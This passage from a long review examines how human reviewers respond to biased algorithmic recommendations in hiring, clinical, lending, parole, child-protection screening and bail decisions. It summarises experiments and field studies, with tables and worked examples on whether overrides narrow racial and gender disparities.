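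This matters for case-by-case correction because reviewers often have only their own independent impression to compare with the tool's score. In the earlier accent-fault example, the manager's sensitivity (d′) was only 0.4, so the fault was already very hard to notice. If months of low scores lead the manager to rate the same applicants 2 points lower, half of the 4-point discrepancy disappears and d′ falls to 0.2, making the fault even harder to notice.

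### Effects of longer use

All these experiments were short. The European professionals judged 12 pairs of applicants, and the American participants screened candidates for four jobs in about 25 minutes. A recruiter or caseworker may use the same tool for years. Over that time, some reviewers might learn from feedback where the tool fails, while others might stop checking it. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The researchers believed the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria.

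Most trials are not designed to detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. They propose measuring two effects separately:

- The *habituation effect* is the difference in results between people who have had the tool all along and people using it for the first time.
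- The *skilling effect* is the difference in results between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it.

In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2, people who had used the AI had an error rate of 18 percent after it was removed, compared with 5 percent for people who had not used it. This is a harmful skilling effect of 13 percentage points.

To measure both effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving reviewers the tool at different times, withdrawing it from some at different times, and having some reviewers use it throughout and others never use it. An employer could do this while introducing a hiring tool. If recruiters who had just lost the tool rejected more of the suitable applicants from one group than recruiters who had never used it, the employer would know that switching it off had not been enough to undo its effect.

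## Explanations, warnings and other aids for reviewers

Reviewers might be better at resisting a biased tool if institutions gave them more help. An employer could word the tool's advice less forcefully, show what the advice is based on, disclose how the tool treats each group, or train managers to expect errors. Researchers have tested versions of all four aids, mostly in short online experiments. An aid that only makes reviewers override the tool more often is of limited use, because they also need to override it in the right cases.

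### Flags instead of recommendations

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested milder wording. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

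Some participants had no AI. Others received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation (to call the police or to send medical help) or a flag that appeared only when the model detected a risk of violence. A flag conveyed the same information as a recommendation to call the police.

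The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that a participant called the police. A value of 1 means his identity made no difference.

| Advice | Clinicians, African-American man | Clinicians, Muslim man | Non-experts, African-American man | Non-experts, Muslim man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendations | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

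Only the four values for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, for example, odds 1.54 times as high would mean they called the police for about 40 percent of African-American men in the same situation.

The flags did less harm because people mostly ignored them. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician did so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no significant effect. But non-experts also ignored flags from an unbiased model, so they lost its good advice. Clinicians did respond to unbiased flags, and Adam and colleagues suggest they may have ignored the biased ones because the model flagged so many calls that it seemed unreasonable. If so, the clinicians noticed that there were too many flags, which is easier than noticing that certain groups were flagged more often.

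*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also found that recommendations shift experts' response thresholds as much as novices'. Replacing recommendations with flags therefore makes sense when reviewers are fairer than the tool. Adam and colleagues' participants showed no bias without AI, although they might have shown some if race had been implied rather than stated. But the German professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study already favoured German applicants, and a flag they ignored would have left that preference in place.

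### Highlighting parts of an X-ray

An explanation could help more than a flag if it shows the reviewer that a particular output rests on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

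Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how much the models raised or lowered that figure, in percentage points.

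| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, which could easily be chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI. MDedge reports that accuracy fell with the biased model mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have (lower specificity).

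The University of Michigan notes that the highlights drew attention to features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which could have alerted the clinicians. They may not have known how to interpret the highlights. They were also younger than average and were answering an online survey, so more experienced doctors on a ward might do better. But highlights may add little even when the AI is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

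### Highlighting gendered words

An explanation that reveals something discriminatory might be harder to overlook. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 lay people whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. An AI suggested an answer for each and got six wrong, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

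A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlighted words related to gender, such as pronouns and "husband". The two sets of highlights came from different models, but the researchers chose biographies for which both models gave the same answer, so all participants received the same suggestions, including the same errors.

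In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at an average of 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw job-related words. They also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often. Their decisions were no more accurate, with 58.0 percent correct, compared with 56.9 percent among participants who saw job-related words and 59.5 percent among those who saw no explanation. None of these differences was significant. People who thought the AI was less fair overrode more of its suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

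The gendered highlights still halved the gap between how often participants mistook women professors for teachers and how often they mistook men professors for teachers, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points. Without explanations, participants made this mistake about 41.3 percent of the women and 21.9 percent of the men. The highlights narrowed the gap because participants then made the mistake less often about women and more often about men. They changed how readily participants judged someone to be a professor, without making them better at telling professors from teachers. Someone who mainly wants errors to fall equally on both sexes could reasonably welcome the smaller gap, and some women professors did benefit. But an employer that tracked only the gap might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had learned to spot the AI's mistakes.

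Job-related highlights had the opposite effect and widened the gaps. Participants found the AI fairer and overrode fewer of its stereotypical suggestions about men, although it was no less biased. A vendor could exploit this by choosing explanations that make a biased tool look fair.

### Disclosing the gap between groups

Highlighted words show what a model relies on, but not how much worse it treats one group. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) told participants about this disparity directly. Their 350 lay participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which disadvantaged graduates of women's colleges.

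Each participant assessed ten applicants, learned about the bias, and then assessed ten more. In each batch, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Participants were told that women's acceptance rate was only about 65 percent of men's and should be at least 80 percent. Some also saw a chart of how much each fact about an applicant had contributed to the prediction. The table shows how the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates changed in the participants' own decisions.

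| Aid | Compared with | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | No aid | Fell | Fell |
| Disclosure | No aid | No significant change | No significant change |
| Chart and disclosure | Chart alone | No significant change | Rose |
| Chart and disclosure | No aid | No significant change | No significant change |

The chart made decisions less fair even when participants could see that the model was using gender and recognised that this was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the predictions. Disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the chart. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone received the disclosure halfway through and nobody assessed a second batch without it. Participants' decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition, but the aids did not help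 them reduce the bias further.

One likely reason is that the disclosure didn't show which decisions to change. A participant could have equalised the acceptance rates in a batch by accepting one more woman, but had to guess which of the three rejected women would repay. Others were not persuaded that anything was wrong. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A participant without a chart overrode a woman's rejection after seeing the model approve a man with the same occupation.

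### A bias display for parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole, using profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations next to a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. A red line on the chart showed how large the bias was and which group it disadvantaged, and bars showed how much each fact about the candidate contributed to it.

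The AI was not biased. The researchers balanced its recommendations across race, sex and whether the person later reoffended, so it was right half the time for every group. They generated the charts from random numbers and made half of them show high bias. The experiment therefore tested how people react to a display of bias, and could not test whether they would correct a biased model.

The gaps in the table are the average differences, in percentage points, between how a participant treated two groups, whichever group came off worse.

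| Measure | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in parole denials between races | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But the gaps would have shrunk anyway, because participants made more decisions in each successive condition. Someone who judges only four people of each race will often do better on one race by luck. If a participant is equally accurate for both races, at 60 percent (about the average in all three conditions), binomial probability gives an average gap in accuracy of 27 points with four cases per race, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The gaps in the experiment were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues write that they simulated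 this problem beforehand and found no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

Participants agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that was not significant. After a short introductory video, they correctly identified the amount of bias on the chart about 65 percent of the time and its direction about 60 percent. They also found the version with the chart significantly harder to use, so a busy parole board would probably want something simpler.

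### Warnings and training

A warning is easier to add than a new display, but Vicente and Matute's warning only partly prevented carried-over bias. The Joint Research Centre's warning did not make professionals warier of a discriminatory AI than of a fair one.

Longer training does not make people immune to automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of these doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions for some of the doctors. About 70 percent of each group consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic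 reasoning. The trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, because every participant had taken the training.

DecenTrialz's trial listing *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a more specific prompt, designed by researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences. It shows doctors the AI's overall accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This could direct attention to cases where the AI's confidence is low, but it is less suited to systematic bias, because an AI can report high confidence even when it is wrong about a whole group. Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. If an AI is right about 92 percent of patients in a group that makes up five-sixths of the total, and about 80 percent of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 90 percent.

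People who are fair on their own can still follow a biased AI, and training them to recognise their own prejudices does not address this. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an implicit association test had no clear effect.

Extra work can also weaken a warning's effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. An employer that warns managers about bias but requires a written justification for every override may therefore lose much of the warning's benefit. Wang and Baiocchi add that people can develop alert fatigue with repeated use, so a warning that works in an hour-long experiment may not keep working for a year.

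### Using group figures in a single decision

Goyal and colleagues' disclosure was the only one of these aids that gave reviewers true information about how a tool treated different groups. Daish and colleagues' chart would do the same if it used real data. Gendered highlights, warnings and training mostly give reviewers more reason to doubt, while X-ray highlights and confidence signals concern one case at a time.

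Group figures can be useful to a reviewer who also has good evidence about individuals. In the invented hiring example, the tool rejects 65 applicants from group B, of whom 25 (38 percent) are suited to the job, and 100 from group A, of whom 20 (20 percent) are suited. If every applicant also submits a work sample, and 60 percent of suited applicants and 20 percent of unsuited ones submit a good one, whatever their score, then 15 of the 23 rejected group B applicants with good samples are suited (65 percent), compared with 12 of 28 from group A (43 percent). A manager with time for 23 extra interviews would find 15 suited people by interviewing the group B applicants with good samples, but at most 12 by interviewing only group A applicants with good samples.

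| How the manager fills the 23 places | Suited applicants found | False negative rate, group A | False negative rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no extra invitations | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| At random among rejected applicants with good samples | 12 | 15% | 36% |
| Rejected group B applicants with good samples | 15 | 20% | 20% |

Using the group figures, the manager finds more of the applicants who are suited to the job and closes the gap in false negative rates. But rejected applicants from group A with equally good samples get no interview because of their ethnic group. The manager also needs accurate figures for each group, which one person's caseload rarely provides.

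An employer with such figures could use them to correct the tool itself. Goyal and colleagues would prefer this too, but point out that an organisation may have limited access to a model someone else built, or may be able to remove its bias only superficially. Disclosing the gap to reviewers may then be one of the few options left, and it would probably work better if reviewers also had something like the work sample to help them choose which decisions to change.

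## Overrides at child protection hotlines

Workers at American child protection hotlines use risk scores to make real decisions about families. They also know why someone has reported a family, which the score may not reflect, whereas most of the reviewers in the previous sections had little information of their own to check the tool's advice against. Studies of hotline workers are the strongest field evidence that reviewers can narrow a gap between groups.

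### How Allegheny County screens calls

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has about 1.2 million residents. State law requires the county to investigate every report alleging what the law defines as child abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator for the other reports, which make up about 85 percent of the total and mostly allege neglect. An investigation can bring help to a child in danger, but it is intrusive and can end with a court placing the child in foster care. About half of all reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of the county's residents are Black.

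In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records such as earlier reports, jail stays and use of public mental health services. Race is not an input. The first version predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. It turned each prediction into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and workers saw the highest score for any child in the family.

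A caseworker takes the call, searches the records, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor makes the final decision. When the foster-care score is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate. The screen labels these cases "mandatory", but the supervisor can override the label by documenting a reason.

### The racial gap with and without workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a simulated policy of following the tool automatically, under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or higher, the range the screen marks as high risk. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9 percentage points with workers deciding and would have been 20 under the simulated policy.

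The county then told the researchers that their data had problems, such as duplicate ID numbers for some children, and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results with the corrected data. The table gives the share of children investigated in each version of the analysis.

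| Data and decision-maker | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original: workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original: tool alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |
| Corrected: workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Corrected: workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

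The main result held up in the corrected data, where the gap in workers' decisions was still less than half what the tool alone would have produced. But the workers' gap barely changed when the tool was introduced, so they may have avoided the tool's wider gap mostly by deciding much as they had before.

The correction also reversed the result on accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone would have made the right decision for 51.0 percent of children, and the workers did so for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4 percent and the workers 50.4 percent. Neither comparison is very informative, because Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and the county's decision to investigate can itself affect both outcomes. The workers also said they were mostly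 judging whether the child was safe now, which is different from predicting those outcomes.

In the corrected data, the simulated policy would have investigated about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47 percent, which is another reason the two are not quite comparable. But a stricter cutoff would not have removed the racial gap. If the county had investigated only the cases labelled mandatory, it would have investigated 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still wider than the workers' gap, even though this policy would have reached far fewer families.

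A narrower gap is also not necessarily fairer, and Cheng and colleagues did not estimate how much of the tool's gap reflected real differences in danger.

### Which recommendations the workers rejected

Cheng and colleagues attribute the narrower gap partly to workers' decisions not to investigate some children whom the tool alone would have investigated. Those children made up 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children. But the simulated policy selected many more Black children to begin with. The next table, calculated from the original data, shows how often workers investigated children for whom the policy would have made the same decision.

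| Decision under the simulated policy | Black children the workers investigated | White children the workers investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 69% | 65% |
| Do not investigate | 45% | 40% |

The gap narrowed because workers disagreed with the tool so often, in both directions and for both groups. They were not more willing to override it on behalf of Black children, since in both rows they were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one. That difference doesn't prove that workers were biased, because Black children tended to have higher scores within each row.

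If workers had investigated 67 percent of the children in the first row and 42 percent in the second, regardless of race, the 20-point gap would have shrunk to:

(0.67 − 0.42) × 20 = 5 points

Random reversals would also narrow a gap, as in the earlier fraud example, so we can't tell from the narrower gap whether the workers overrode the tool in the right cases.

### How the workers explained their decisions

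The workers' accounts suggest that their overrides followed a pattern. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Nine of the thirteen thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies, and too low if they did not. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance go to private therapists, whose records the county doesn't have.

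The researchers watched a caseworker handle a report about a family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The caseworker predicted a high score, and the tool gave a 20. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating the home and wanted to override the score. Another family scored only 11 after a friend reported the mother for using drugs and neglecting her four children. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation together with a recent truancy report, worries about the children's teeth and the young age of some of them.

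Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so a worker who gives less weight to that contact will tend to narrow the racial gap even without considering race. One supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome." Five caseworkers did consider race, because they believed people report Black families more readily. One suspected that a dentist had failed to report the severe neglect of a boy's teeth because the boy was white.

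Individual overrides could plausibly change a group's results in this way. The workers believed they knew a general weakness of the tool, and they could see from each file whether the family was likely to be affected. Their position was similar to that of a doctor who knows about a race coefficient, except that they also had other evidence about the family and did not have to defy professional guidelines.

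However, the interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed workers the racial figures before asking how they had tried to be fair. The workers may therefore have given a flattering explanation for a good result. They may also have been partly wrong about the tool. The county has said that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits had.

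### When the tool showed the wrong score

A software fault provided a better test of whether workers overrode the tool in the right cases. From August 2016, some of the tool's database searches wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw until December 2017 with the scores the tool should have shown. The data contain 27,575 records, each about one child in one report.

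Workers overrode the default by declining to investigate 43 percent of the cases that the screen wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34 percent of all cases with that label.

The pattern is clearer for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers judged well. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators accepted more than half of the underscored ones into child welfare services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

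De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among all the families that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when it showed a foster-care score more than 12 points too low.

The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the tool. They still had the allegation and could look up the family's correct history, so they could reach a sound decision without asking where the score came from. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they question whether people hired later would do as well.

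### Why a wrong score is easier to catch than a biased one

Suppose a family has five earlier reports, but the faulty search returns none and the tool shows a score of 6. The caseworker opens the records, finds all five and has a good reason to doubt the score.

Suppose the search works, but teachers and neighbours made five reports about a Black family for behaviour that would have led to only three about a white family. The tool shows a score of 16, and the caseworker opens the records and finds five reports, which seem to confirm it. Nothing in the file shows that no one would have made two of those reports if the family were white. The nurse who checked a model's output against the bedside oximeter had the same problem.

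The software fault could also make one family's score wrong by many points, while a bias may shift a whole group's scores by only one or two. A shift that small is as hard to notice in a single file as the hiring tool's accent fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the correctly calculated score as the right answer. If that score was itself too high for Black families, a worker who followed it would still appear to have made a good decision. The study is strong evidence that workers can catch a malfunction, but for that reason only weak evidence that they can catch a bias built into the data.

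### What the tool added to the workers' judgment

Cheng and colleagues studied how workers changed the results the tool would have produced alone. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied how workers' results changed once they had the tool. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding those the county had to investigate.

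Before the tool was introduced, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Differences between the reports explained some of the original gap, but among reports with similar details and the same risk score, workers had still been 6.4 points more likely to investigate those involving a Black child. That gap shrank by 3.1 points.

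The tool reduced the racial gap most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the default to investigate usually applied and workers had the least discretion. The gap there fell by 6.0 points, from 9.2.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies compare workers using the tool with different alternatives. In both studies, workers with the tool left a gap of about 7 or 8 points. This is smaller than both the 17.9 points that the tool alone would have produced and the 10.9 points that Rittenhouse and colleagues found for workers alone.

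A tool with a wide racial gap of its own can still narrow the gap in workers' decisions. Suppose that workers on their own would investigate 70 percent of the Black families and 60 percent of the white families with top scores. Because of the default, they also investigate half of the families they would otherwise have left alone. The rates rise to 85 and 80 percent, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5. But top scores are more common among Black families, so following the score in every case would still produce a wide overall gap.

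The evidence that the tool narrowed the workers' gap is weaker than the evidence that the tool alone would have widened it. The county introduced the tool for all workers at once, so another change at the same time may explain the narrowing. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived but then rebounded, although the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, which start only in 2015, show a fall of just 0.7 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

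In an earlier evaluation, racial disparities shrank partly because the county opened cases on more white families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group for child protection reform, objected that putting more white parents under supervision is not an achievement. Needless investigations could indeed narrow the gap.

Rittenhouse and colleagues have some evidence against this. Reports that workers chose not to investigate, but that were followed by a foster-care placement within six months, fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of all reports about white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those about Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation also fell, by 18 percent for each group. The tool seems to have helped workers find high-risk white children they would previously have missed. This reading assumes that foster care is a reliable sign of danger,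 which some of the caseworkers who spoke to Cheng and colleagues disputed.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills avoided the problems of a before-and-after comparison by running a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomised whether a team could see a family's risk score. It covered 4,681 children.

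The Colorado tool came from a research group that Vaithianathan helps lead. It also gave a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be placed in foster care within two years, but it did not recommend a decision. The trial therefore shows how workers combine a score with their own judgment, and only indirectly how well they override a recommendation.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions with injuries, or about one fewer for every 29 children. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower for these children, and that difference was significant (p = 0.046).

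The teams with scores seem to have chosen better which families to investigate among those with similar scores. They did not investigate more families than the teams without scores, or investigate high-scoring families more often. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than the children whom teams without scores decided not to investigate, although this difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries more often when they visited families chosen by teams with scores.

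The result on race is large but may not be robust. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at that risk level, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Seeing a low number may have made workers compare these children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, the score reduced workers' bias, whereas case-by-case correction relies on workers to catch discriminatory scores.

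But only 170 of the children were Black, just under 4 percent. The analysis splits them into four groups by risk level and access to the score, and the smallest group may contain as few as 23 children. Because workers make one decision for all the siblings in a household, that group could represent fewer than 15 independent decisions. Across all risk levels, investigations of Black children fell by 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

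Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but Grimon and Mills could not distinguish these changes from zero. An earlier version of their paper reported a highly significant joint result, which they now attribute to a problem with a statistical software command.

### Workers with the score compared with the score alone

State law requires the Colorado county to investigate some reports regardless of the family's history, so Grimon and Mills could not test a group in which the tool's scores alone determined which children were investigated. They instead simulated a policy of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, about the same share that the workers investigated.

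Estimating the resulting harm required guessing what would have happened to children whom the policy treated differently from the workers. One assumption, which favored the tool, was that any child the workers investigated but the tool would have left alone would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, unless investigations prevent an implausibly large amount of harm, children fared slightly better when workers used the score than under the simulated policy, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

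Comparing investigation rates requires fewer assumptions. The simulated policy would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller when workers used the score than under the simulated policy, although some estimates are imprecise. As in Pennsylvania, workers' decisions reflected only part of the disparity in the tool's scores.

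Grimon and Mills also asked whether a stricter rule would help, such as requiring an investigation of every child who scores 20. Among children at that level whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule would therefore have corrected little in Colorado, whereas the default in Allegheny County seems to have mattered a good deal.

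### The conditions these workers had

In both counties, workers had important information that the score did not use. The Colorado agency deliberately kept the current allegation out of its model, partly to remind workers that their own diligence still mattered. Their notes suggest that this helped. Teams that had the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention who else was in the family, and were also more likely to mention what was new or urgent. Almost all the benefits came in complex cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. By contrast, the hiring manager in the earlier example reads a transcript from the same software that produced the score.

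Workers also discussed cases with each other. The Colorado teams discussed each report until everyone agreed. In Allegheny County, at least two people handled every report, and workers often asked colleagues about difficult cases. Discussion may prevent one person's prejudice from deciding a case. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity on some measures in bigger teams, but team size was not random, so other differences between teams could explain this.

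The hotline workers also had real authority to disagree. The Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score, yet they consulted it in at least 73 percent of cases. Allegheny County's supervisors regularly overrode even the mandatory label, though one caseworker there, whose recommendations a supervisor could reject, complained of having "very limited power". The Polish employment advisers formally had the same authority to disagree, but their managers discouraged them from using it.

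No study varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which mattered most, or whether a bank or hospital that copied them would get similar results. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's call screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed, except in rare cases such as a child's death. Other reviewers have asked for this kind of feedback. Without it, the screeners had little chance to find out which of their overrides had been mistakes.

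## Overrides by judges and recruiters

Overrides can narrow or widen a disparity, depending on whose cases reviewers override. Hotline workers in Pennsylvania left a narrower racial gap than their tool would have produced alone, but judges in Kentucky left a wider one because they followed the same lenient recommendation more often for white defendants than for Black defendants.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

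In Kentucky, a court employee phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. From March 2011 to mid-2013, the employee calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. Another pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. The employee told the judge whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the total itself.

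In June 2011 a new state law left the scoring unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90 percent of cases qualified for the recommendation. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32 percent of cases.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares about 142,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Defendants with high scores served as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, the rates were about 31 and 30 percent, respectively.

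If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get this kind of release, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. After the law, a gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores, where there had been no consistent gap before.

Judges overrode the recommendation very often for both groups. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendation, the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by 4, from 63 to 67 percent.

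The racial result comes from the 2024 version of Albright's paper. The revision (Albright, 2025) focuses on the average effect of the recommendation and leaves race out of the abstract and conclusion. It also discusses at length how the law made judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80 percent of cases. Some of the change in 2011 may therefore have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time.

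### How unequal overriding widens a gap

Suppose a tool recommends leniency for a share t of each group, judges follow a share a of those recommendations, and nobody else receives leniency. A group's rate of lenient decisions is then t × a. With W for white and B for Black defendants, the gap is:

t_W a_W − t_B a_B = ā(t_W − t_B) + t̄(a_W − a_B)

Here ā and t̄ are the averages of the two groups' values. The first term is the tool's own gap, reduced by the overrides, and the second is the gap that unequal overriding adds.

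If the tool recommends leniency for 92 percent of white defendants and 88 percent of Black defendants, and judges follow 50 percent of those recommendations for white defendants and 40 percent for Black defendants, then 46 percent of white defendants and 35.2 percent of Black defendants receive leniency on its recommendation. The tool accounts for 1.8 points of this 10.8-point gap, and the judges' overrides account for the other 9. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would have been 4 points.

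This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In the next example, two invented counties have one judge each, and the tool recommends leniency for everyone.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Recommendations the judge follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 900 | 100 | 60% |
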